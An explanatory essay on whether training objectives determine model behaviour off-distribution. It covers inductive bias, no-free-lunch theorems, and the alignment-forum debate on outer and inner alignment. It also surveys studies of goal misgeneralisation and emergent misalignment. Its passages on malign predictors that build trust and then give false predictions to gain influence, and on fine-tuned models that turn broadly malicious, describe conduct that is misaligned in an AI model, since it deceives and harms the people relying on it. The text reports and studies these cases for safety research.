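# Whether a prediction objective settles what a model does on inputs it has never seen

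## Prediction, loss and inductive bias: the terms needed

A prediction objective is a training goal that scores a model by how much probability it gives to the outputs in its data. Developers use such objectives to train weather models, image classifiers and large language models, which first learn to guess the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The score measures a model only on the data that developers collected, so two models with the same score can still give different answers when people use them on new inputs.

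Learning theory, the mathematical study of inference from data, addresses how far the objective determines a model's answers on unseen inputs. Philosophers have long discussed a more general form of this question as the problem of induction. Since 2020, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, have argued about it too. They worry that a model could predict well in every test and then fail, perhaps harmfully, once people rely on it.

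### Training a predictor

The data are a list of examples (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output that went with it. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or a fragment of one. The model, written q(y|x), takes an input and returns a probability for every possible output. A loss function computes a penalty from these probabilities and the actual output y. The training algorithm, in most current systems a form of gradient descent, then changes the model's internal numbers in many small steps, each chosen to lower the average penalty.

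The standard penalty for prediction is log loss, −log₂ q(y|x), where y is the output that actually occurred. A model that gave this output probability 1 pays nothing. Probability 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and probability zero costs an infinite amount, so log loss punishes confident mistakes severely. (Taking the logarithm to another base changes the unit and nothing else.)

Suppose a model forecasts rain from a barometer, and the data contain four days with a low reading, three wet and one dry. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.75 on such days, its log loss is about 0.42 bits for each wet day and 2 bits for the dry one, an average of 0.81. This average is the loss on the sample. The expected loss is the average over everything the weather could produce, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the true chance of rain at a low reading is 0.6, the expected loss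 on such days is about 1.05 bits.

| Forecast chance of rain | Average loss on the four days (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.77 |

Of all fixed forecasts, 0.75 has the lowest loss on the four days, but its expected loss is higher than that of a forecast of 0.5, because the four days happened to be wetter than usual. With thousands of such days, the average loss in the sample would be close to the expected loss, and the forecast with the lowest sample loss would move towards 0.6. Developers therefore collect as much data as they can, and they keep some of it out of training as a test set so that they can estimate the expected loss from examples that did not influence the model.

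### Distributions and support

An expected loss is always taken over a particular distribution. The training distribution is the process that produces the training examples, and a test set drawn from it measures expected loss on that distribution alone. The deployment distribution is the process that produces the inputs the model receives in use. The two may coincide, as when a factory trains a camera on its own products and never changes those products, but they rarely do for general-purpose systems. Lukas Finnveden (2021) points out in the AI Alignment Forum post *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that the internet text used to train the language model GPT-3 is very small compared with the set of all prompts a user could type.

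The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If the keeper of the barometer wrote down the weather only when the reading was low, high readings would lie outside the support of the training distribution. The expected loss would contain no term for them, so the model's score would be the same whether it forecast rain at a high reading with probability 0.01 or 0.99. An off-distribution input is one to which the training distribution gives no probability or almost none.

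Collecting more data can fill gaps left by a short record, but not gaps left by the rule for choosing what to record. If a low reading with an east wind is merely missing from the first four days, a longer record will eventually include one. But if the keeper's rule leaves out high readings, a longer record compiled by the same rule will never include them.

A predictor is optimal if no other predictor beats it on a given loss and distribution. The word "optimal" is therefore incomplete unless both are stated, and Finnveden observes that it is often hard to tell which distribution a speaker has in mind.

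### Choosing among the predictors that fit

Fitting the data and choosing among the fits are separate steps, although a training algorithm usually performs both at once. Take three points on a graph, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and look for a curve that passes through them. The straight line y = x does. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

whatever the number c, because the added term is zero at each of the three points. At x = 4 the added term equals 6c. The line therefore predicts 4 there, the curve with c = 1 predicts 10, and the curve with c = −1 predicts −2. All of them have zero error on the data. The wave y = x + sin(πx) has zero error as well, and it departs from the line even between the points: at x = 2.5 it stands at 3.5.

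Most people would draw the line, although it fits the points no better than the wave does. They are adding a rule of their own, such as "take the simplest curve". Someone who knew the points were tide readings might sensibly add a different rule and draw the wave.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm pick one predictor among those that fit the data equally well. The term is neutral here, since an algorithm without any bias would have no grounds for an answer at x = 4. In a neural network, the sources of bias include the architecture, the starting values of the internal numbers, the steps gradient descent takes through the possible settings of those numbers, and any explicit penalty on complexity. Nobody can simply write the bias down as a formula, and researchers mostly learn about it by training networks and looking at what they do.

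In Bayesian statistics, the inductive bias is written as a formula called the prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior.

Suppose somebody starts with probability 0.6 on the line y = x, 0.2 on the curve with c = 1, and 0.2 on the flat line y = 2. The three points rule out the flat line. The other two hypotheses gave the data the same probability, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio between them is still three to one, because when hypotheses fit the data equally well, the posterior keeps the ratio from the prior. The forecast for x = 4 is therefore 4 with probability 0.75 and 10 with probability 0.25. Someone who started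 with the opposite preference would reach the opposite forecast from the same data without any error of reasoning. An observation at x = 4 would distinguish the two hypotheses, but the process that generates the data may never produce one.

A prior is a convenient but idealised model of inductive bias. The result of a real training run also depends on how the algorithm searches, and the search may never reach the hypothesis that a given prior favours. In the discussion of his post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) remarks that in practice the search and the prior can blend into a single inductive bias.

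### Outer alignment, inner alignment and mesa-optimisers

Alignment researchers brought three further terms to the question, and the definitions below are first approximations.

Outer alignment is the question of whether people would like a model that actually optimised for the given loss. A news service that rewards its ranking system for clicks has an outer alignment problem if maximising clicks would fill the page with rubbish.

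Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained model tries to accomplish the objective its developers trained it on. Even a model with an excellent training score may not, because some other aim may have led to the same behaviour on all the training examples.

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself performs optimisation, by searching for outputs or plans that serve some goal. That goal need not match the loss function that gradient descent minimised during training.

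The first two definitions follow Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). They use vocabulary he had helped introduce a year earlier in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that one of the main distinctions that paper was meant to draw is between the loss function and the objective a model learns to follow internally.

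Researchers disagree about how to separate outer from inner alignment, including whether the training data and the prior count as part of the objective. Some doubt that the division helps. Alex Turner objects to the strategy of writing what people want into a loss function, training on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice of his essay *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argues that each of these steps contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

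### How the question arose

Hubinger's May 2020 overview evaluated eleven plans for building safe AI on several criteria, including outer and inner alignment. Two of the plans use narrow prediction or problem-solving tasks. Under "microscope AI", developers would train a predictive model, inspect its internals to see what it had learned about the data, and use that knowledge in their own decisions without letting the model act. Under "STEM AI", they would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics.

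Hubinger thought it likely that neither plan was outer aligned. He defined outer alignment by how a model behaves at minimal loss, and he treated optimal prediction as Bayesian inference on a universal prior, which gives every computable alternative prior at least a fixed fraction of its probability. (Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by their shortness, is the best-known example.) Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued that such a prior is malign because much of its weight may go to hypotheses that describe agents who predict correctly for a while in order to be believed, then give false predictions to gain influence. If optimal prediction means inference from that prior, it has the same problem. Hubinger noted that the argument relies on a limit that no computer can reach, and that computable approximations "could still be completely fine".

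In January 2021 Finnveden replied that prediction can be outer aligned at its optimum. One of his points was that Hubinger had judged more favourably a plan in which a model learns to imitate humans, even though imitating a person amounts to predicting what the person will do and then doing it. A flaw in prediction as such would therefore make that plan fail too.

Finnveden's main argument concerned the meaning of "optimal". There are many universal priors, and they give different predictions. Hubinger required in a footnote that an optimal model achieve the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. By that definition, a model that distorts its answers to gain power is not optimal, because each distorted answer is a worse prediction. A model that answers every scientific question correctly has no freedom to do harm through its answers. Finnveden concluded that malign priors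 belong under inner alignment. He also conceded that, in practice, nobody can easily tell whether a given model is optimal in this sense, since a malign hypothesis can do well on the training and validation data and go wrong only in deployment.

Hubinger and Finnveden meant different things by an "optimal predictor". Hubinger's draws the best inference from a finite body of data, and its answers on inputs outside that data depend on its prior. Finnveden's also predicts the deployment data correctly by definition, so its answers there don't depend on a prior.

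In the comments under Finnveden's post, Demski questioned the term "prediction", which both had relied on. He argued that it is not a well-defined objective, because even with a fixed loss function, expected loss is undefined without a prior. Bayesian inference with a particular prior is well defined, and one can ask whether that is outer aligned. Alternatively, one can take the true target to be loss on the data the model will meet in use. Demski granted that prediction then looks harmless, but said this only moves the problem, because developers don't know how to do well on future data.

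The exchange left three questions open:

1. Does any definition of optimal prediction determine what a model does on inputs outside its training distribution?
2. Is the choice of a learner's inductive bias part of outer alignment or of inner alignment?
3. Can developers shape that bias directly, through data, architecture and training methods, and so do without an idealised theory of induction, that is, a general account of correct inference from data that ignores the limits of computation?

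## Why many predictors are equally optimal

Inputs that the training distribution cannot produce have no effect on a model's score, as with the high readings missing from the barometer record. So if "optimal" means optimal on the training distribution, the answer to the first open question is no, and the proof is only a few lines long.

### The loss and its minimum

Write p(x) for the probability that the training distribution produces input x, and p(y|x) for the probability that output y then follows. The expected log loss of a model q is

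L(q) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(x), summed over all inputs x,

where ℓ(x) is the expected penalty at the single input x:

ℓ(x) = Σ p(y|x) · [−log₂ q(y|x)], summed over all outputs y.

This penalty splits into two parts, ℓ(x) = H(x) + D(x), with

H(x) = Σ p(y|x) · [−log₂ p(y|x)] and D(x) = Σ p(y|x) · log₂ [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

H(x) is the entropy of the outcome, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. No choice of q changes it. D(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. For the barometer's low readings, H is 0.97 bits, and a forecast of 0.75 makes D about 0.08 bits.

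D(x) is never negative. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. We substitute t = q(y|x)/p(y|x) and average both sides over the outputs, with weights p(y|x). The left side becomes −D(x) times a positive constant that converts base-2 logarithms to natural ones. The right side becomes the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, which is at most zero. Hence D(x) ≥ 0, with equality only when q(y|x) = p(y|x) for every y.

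The expected loss is therefore Σ p(x)H(x), which does not depend on the model, plus Σ p(x)D(x), which is zero exactly when q matches p at every input with p(x) > 0. At an input with p(x) = 0, the term p(x)D(x) is zero, so q can take any value there without changing L(q). This last step does not depend on the logarithm, so it also holds for squared error averaged over the training distribution.

### An example with three bits

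Suppose each input has three bits, x1, x2 and x3, so there are eight possible inputs. The training distribution produces only the four whose first two bits are equal (000, 001, 110 and 111), each with probability 1/4, and the label y always equals x1.

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight inputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. The training data fix four of the labels and leave the other four free, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit perfectly. Here are four of them, with their answers on the inputs that never occur in training:

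| Rule | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y = 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = the majority of the three bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rules y = x1 and y = x2 disagree on every unseen input. A predictor that always gives probability 1 to the output of any one of the sixteen functions has an expected log loss of zero. The loss is also zero for any predictor that is certain and correct on the four training inputs, whatever probabilities it gives on the others, so there are infinitely many optimal predictors. More data of the same kind would only repeat the same four inputs.

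A prior produces a definite forecast. Suppose first that it gives all 256 functions equal probability. The data eliminate 240 of them, and the remaining sixteen stay equally probable. On the input 100, eight of the sixteen answer 1 and eight answer 0, so the forecast is 1/2, as it was before any data arrived. Learning the label of 100 would still leave the forecast for 101 at 1/2, because this prior treats the labels of different inputs as independent.

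Suppose that the prior considers only y = x1 and y = x2, and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length in some code, as Solomonoff induction does with programs. If y = x1 takes 3 bits to write and y = x2 takes 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. Both rules fit the data, so the data don't change these weights. The forecast for y = 1 is then 0.8 on the input 100 and 0.2 on the input 010. A code that refers to the second bit more briefly than to the first could swap the two lengths, and the forecasts would then be 0.2 and 0.8.

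| Prior | Loss in training (bits) | Loss on unseen inputs if y = x1 is true | Loss on unseen inputs if y = x2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 256 functions | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 on y = x1, 0.2 on y = x2 | 0 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 0.2 on y = x1, 0.8 on y = x2 | 0 | 2.32 | 0.32 |

Nothing in the training column helps anyone choose between the rows.

### Rare inputs

Few real training distributions exclude an input completely, as this one does. More often the input has a small probability, and the objective constrains the model's forecast only weakly. If a predictor is optimal everywhere except on a set of inputs with total probability d, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by d times its average excess loss on that set.

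Suppose that one training input in a thousand has unequal first bits, and that its label is still x1. A predictor that assigns probability 0.8 to y = x2 on these inputs has an excess loss of 2.32 bits on each of them, but its expected loss rises by only 0.0023 bits. A test set of 500 examples has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such input. More generally, if the expected excess loss over all inputs is below ε, the average excess loss on a rare set with probability d is only guaranteed to be below ε/d.

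Log loss is an exception when a predictor gives probability zero to something that can happen, because the predictor's expected loss is then infinite, however small d is. A Bayesian who took both rules to be exact would also discard y = x2 after one counterexample. The weak constraint concerns the average loss, which gradient descent lowers and developers report.

### Demski's objection to "prediction"

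Demski's complaint in the comments under *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, that prediction is not a well-defined objective, rests on three premises.

1. To optimise is to find the best value of a function that one can evaluate completely.
2. A predictive loss scores one forecast against one outcome, so scoring a whole predictor takes an average over cases.
3. That average needs probabilities, which the loss doesn't supply, so somebody has to specify a prior.

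Demski contrasts prediction with several tasks he considers well defined. One is maximum a posteriori inference with a stated prior, which selects the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. With code lengths of 3 and 5 bits, it selects y = x1 and forecasts 1 on the input 100 with certainty. Another is variational Bayes, which looks for a distribution over hypotheses that fits the data while staying close to the prior. In practice, it searches only a convenient family of distributions. Both rules in the example fit the data equally well, so only closeness to the prior matters, and the search gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

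A third is squared loss with a regulariser, an added penalty on some feature of the model. Let the forecast be w1·x1 + w2·x2. On the training inputs x1 equals x2, so every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 fits perfectly. A very small penalty on w1² + w2² gives weights close to 0.5 and 0.5, so the forecast on every unseen input is about one half. With the same data and loss, a very small penalty on w1² + 4·w2² gives weights close to 0.8 and 0.2, which reproduces the forecasts of the code-length prior.

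The third premise is too strong if "prior" means probabilities over hypotheses. A distribution over inputs and outputs is enough to define an expected loss, as the derivation above did with the training distribution. Adding a penalty to the loss on a finite sample can also define an objective, as Demski's own example shows. In the three-bit case, the expected loss on the training distribution is well defined but has infinitely many minimisers. "Underspecified" is therefore more accurate than "not well defined" once someone has named the training distribution. Demski is still right in practice that the developer has to add something before the problem has a single answer on 100 or 010.

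### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert published a general version of this result in 1996, as his no-free-lunch theorems for learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, restate it for problems with two possible labels. For any learning algorithm, any distribution over a finite set of inputs, and any sample smaller than the whole set, the algorithm's error rate on inputs outside the sample is 1/2 when averaged over all possible labelings of the inputs, with each labeling weighted equally. This is narrower than the claim people often quote the theorems to prove, that all learning algorithms are equally good.

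In the three-bit example, sixteen labellings agree with the training data. Whatever rule an algorithm selects, it makes no errors on the four unseen inputs under one of these labellings, one error under four, two under six, three under four, and four under one, for an average of two. The rules y = x1 and y = x2 both have these same error counts, although they disagree on every unseen input. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the same construction for classifiers in general: for essentially any error rate, one can find a distribution under which a given classifier has that rate on the points outside its training set.

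The theorem assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold for other losses. It fails for log loss. Averaged over the sixteen labellings, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit per unseen input, while forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 each have a loss of 1.32 bits, the average of 0.32 and 2.32. The single best predictor under log loss and a uniform average therefore forecasts 1/2 on every unseen input, regardless of the data it was trained on.

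In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and denies that he was recommending it as a description of the world. His favourite comparison is between cross-validation and anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, a standard practice, trains several algorithms on part of the data and chooses the one that does best on the part held back, while anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. By the theorem, each method beats the other in equally many possible worlds when wins are weighted by their size. Wolpert can't imagine a scientist who doesn't prefer cross-validation, but that preference relies on an assumption about which worlds are likely, and he says that nobody has yet written that assumption down.

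Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the uniform average assumes too much. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally probable, the odds on the next unseen input's label stay fifty-fifty whatever anyone has observed, so the theorem's assumption already rules out learning. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't use an average, which is that for every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. For example, if the true rule is y = x2, a learner that always predicts y = x1 is wrong on half of the eight inputs, while one that predicts y = x2 is right on all of them. The weaker claim is enough to show that data alone don't determine the right generalisation.

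### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point in 1954 without any averaging. He defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first dug up after that date.

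Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts from. It seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a date. But somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would find our word just as contrived.

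The three-bit rules have the same symmetry. Let s equal 1 when the first two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Then s is 0 throughout training, just as the date lies in the future for every emerald examined so far. In terms of x1 and s, the rule y = x2 becomes "copy x1, but flip the answer when s is 1", which seems contrived. In terms of x2 and s, the rule y = x1 needs the exception instead. The code lengths of 3 and 5 bits quantify a preference for one vocabulary over the other.

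Goodman's argument shows that an instruction such as "project the observed pattern into the future" doesn't pick out a forecast, because the observations contain several patterns. It gives no reason to think that "grue" is as good a guide as "green", and it proves nothing about the average performance of learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a problem of description, because even if someone guaranteed that induction works, we would still not know which inferences count as induction. Goodman tried to say which predicates people may project. The no-free-lunch theorems don't require that distinction, because they cover every rule of extrapolation, sensible or not.

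### Restricting the model class

Real learners never choose among all 256 functions, and restricting the choice can settle what a learner predicts on unseen inputs. A learner that can read only the first bit has four functions available: always 0, always 1, x1, and the opposite of x1. Only y = x1 fits the training data, which fixes the answer on every unseen input. A learner that can read only the second bit gets an equally definite but opposite answer from the same data, so the answer depends on the restriction.

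Learning theory offers guarantees for restricted classes of rules, and they hold whatever the true distribution is. The simplest concerns empirical risk minimisation, which selects a rule that makes the fewest errors on the sample from a class F supplied by the user. For a finite class and n independent examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the expected error rate of the selected rule exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n), where |F| is the number of rules in the class. For a thousand examples and all 256 Boolean functions, this bound is about 0.053.

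That number is consistent with the sixteen-way tie, even though it implies that a thousand examples are nearly enough to choose among all 256 functions. The error rate in the bound is the rate on fresh examples from the distribution that produced the sample. A fresh example is again 000, 001, 110 or 111, and all sixteen remaining functions get those right. The bound therefore holds for each of them, but it doesn't limit their errors on 100.

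Large neural networks also make it harder to attribute predictions on unseen inputs to the choice of model class. Convolutional networks can fit images with random labels, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recall in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, so their model class excludes very little. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that gradient descent can reach many settings of a network's weights that give zero training error, and that the setting it reaches affects how the network generalises. Much of the bias towards particular predictors must therefore come from how training searches the model class.

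### Models that give every text a probability

One might also object that no text lies outside the distribution for a language model. The model's last step converts scores into probabilities that are always positive, so it gives some probability to every possible string of tokens.

But the weight p(x) in the expected loss comes from the process that produced the data, and the model's own probabilities appear only inside the logarithm. A predictor that gives y = 1 a probability of 0.2 on the input 010 also gives both labels positive probability there, even though training provided no information about 010. The architecture makes all the probabilities positive, which protects the model against infinite loss but doesn't make its forecasts accurate.

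If the process behind the training text gives every string some probability, because people might type anything, then the result about rare inputs applies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, and a training set of a hundred trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of them. For nearly all the rest, p(x) is so small that even a very large error there would leave the expected loss almost unchanged. Language models do give sensible continuations of many sentences that nobody has written before, so something carries over from the training strings to new ones. What carries over depends on inductive bias, because the loss on the training strings doesn't determine it.

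### Is the real world biased towards simplicity?

In the most substantial reply to Wolpert, Goldblum and colleagues accept his mathematics but reject its relevance. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs a given string. Almost no long strings have short programs. For example, at most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. So when Wolpert averages over all labellings equally, nearly all the weight goes to labellings without any pattern.

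Goldblum and colleagues use this to derive their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels of a large data set are uniformly random, then with high probability no classifier with a short description can do appreciably better than guessing, even on that data set. This is because a good classifier can be used to compress the labels, by storing the classifier and its few mistakes instead. For example, suppose a data set has a million random binary labels and a 10,000-bit program can describe the classifier. Guessing takes 1 bit per label, and the theorem implies that the classifier can save only about 0.01 of a bit per label, apart from small terms.

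Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data and two standard image collections, then used the networks to compress the real labels, in most cases to far below the length that random labels would need. They also found that networks favour simple patterns. They generated number sequences, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, from short arithmetic expressions and measured the probability that GPT-3 models gave them. This probability fell exponentially as the expression grew more complex, and the larger models gave simple sequences more probability than the smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple sequences of ten binary symbols far more often than would be expected by chance.

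They conclude that no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models, because real problems share a structure that networks already tend to find. This is a persuasive explanation of why one kind of network works on so many tasks, but a much weaker reply to underspecification. The guarantees they compute concern fresh examples from the same distribution, and they themselves distinguish whether a learner can handle a problem from how it performs on test inputs outside its training distribution. In the three-bit example, a preference for simplicity would rule out most of the sixteen functions, but it would leave y = x1 and y = x2 ranked close together at the top, in an order that depends on the language used to measure their length.

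Wolpert had already answered an earlier attempt to refute him that used algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity. He says such work assumes a prior that favours short programs and then finds that some algorithms do better under that prior, which his theorems allow. He also extends the no-free-lunch result from worlds to priors over worlds, showing that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this extension inconclusive because a uniform average over priors needs justification just as a uniform average over worlds does. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability that the universe will present one learning problem rather than another.

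Their own reply to Wolpert makes no assumption about the world as a whole. They borrow the philosopher Elliott Sober's observation that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all of them need the same one. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model, and the model (a class of rules, or a prior) contains the assumption for the case at hand. Such an algorithm can have what they call a model-relative justification. Given a class F that is not too large for the sample, minimising training errors leads towards the best rule in F and maximising them leads towards the worst. This is a good reason to prefer the first procedure, even though Wolpert's theorem holds. The two procedures come out equal under his uniform average only because the best and worst rules in F are then both about as good as guessing.

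None of this justifies the choice of F. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction between justification relative to a model and absolute justification, and holds that no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect the search for one to lead back through earlier assumptions to the ordinary problem of induction.

The relative justification also does not determine what a model predicts on inputs outside the training distribution. Suppose F contains only y = x1 and y = x2. Both rules make zero errors on the training data and tie for best in the class, and the guarantee holds whichever one the algorithm returns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the method as including "some arbitrary rule for breaking ties", and here that rule decides the answer on every unseen input.

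## What trained networks show about equal loss and different behaviour

Arbitrary choices in how a neural network is trained help determine which of several equally good predictors training produces. One is the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers can therefore test for underspecification by training the same network several times, changing only the seed, and comparing the resulting models on kinds of input that the training data lacked.

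### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one hundred copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller data set, in this case MNLI, which consists of pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run began with the same BERT weights, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and in the order of the examples.

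On held-out MNLI examples, the hundred models had accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also tended to make the same mistakes, and two models gave the same answer on an average of 93.1 per cent of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped. The models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, and nobody could have predicted from their MNLI scores which would do well.

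The models performed about equally well in five of the six main categories of HANS. In the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, and that a learner with a weak bias is equally likely to end in any of them.

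Later work on the same hundred models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the models that used the shortcut and those that used syntax lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss. Moving from one basin to the other means passing through parameter settings with higher loss.

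Noise from a finite test set cannot explain a spread from 0 to 66 per cent, but it can account for much of a smaller difference between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another sentence-pair task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With the noise from the particular test examples removed, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation would therefore disappear on a large enough test set, while nearly all of the larger model's would remain.

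### Separating underspecification from misleading data

A model can also fail in use because the wrong rule predicts well on its training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and one image classifier learned to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so even an optimal predictor on those photographs would use the marks. Every model trained well on such data should therefore have the same defect.

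D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out score. To distinguish this problem from one caused by the data, they retrain a system, varying only choices that leave the score unchanged, such as the seed, and then apply stress tests. A stress test may compare results across subgroups of patients, add noise to all the images, or alter a single input to see whether the output changes as it should. If all the retrained models get worse by the same amount, the data are the likely cause, but if their results differ, the procedure is underspecified.

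D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to production-quality systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found such a spread in all four, so McCoy's result was not peculiar to BERT or HANS. They also report that pushing a system towards the desired behaviour need not lower its held-out score. This is what we would expect if the better-behaved model was among those tied for the best score.

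However, retraining with different seeds can expose a choice between predictors only if the seed affects which one the learner selects. If the learner's bias always selects the same predictor from those that fit the training data, the retrained models will agree even though the objective left the choice open.

### Agents that agree on the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, which scores actions by a reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every level. Although the objective was not prediction, the training data likewise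 did not distinguish between the two behaviours.

Agents trained with a coin at the end of the level generally ran past it to the end when the experimenters moved it, still avoiding the obstacles. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but appears to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so comparing seeds would not have revealed it.

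In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in training distinguished yellow things from lines, so the choice depended on the network's bias towards colour. That bias would have produced the wrong behaviour if the designers had wanted the agent to find lines.

These preferences differed in strength. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In the maze with the cheese, agents still used the corner as a guide when the cheese appeared at random within a small region around it, even though the training data already contained evidence against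 doing so. They stopped only when that region was quite large.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the same kind of gap in large language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The loss concerned only code, but the model also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. They named this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and in 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

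Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that insecure code did not have it either when the request presented the code as teaching material. The code in the harmful and educational versions was nearly identical, so the code alone cannot explain the change.

At least two kinds of model would fit the 6,000 examples. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, and the other is malicious in general. The examples contain no questions about dictators and cannot distinguish between the two kinds of model.

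Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 queries in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers from any of the fields, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. A reasoning model also became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be selecting a representation the model already has.

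They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment.

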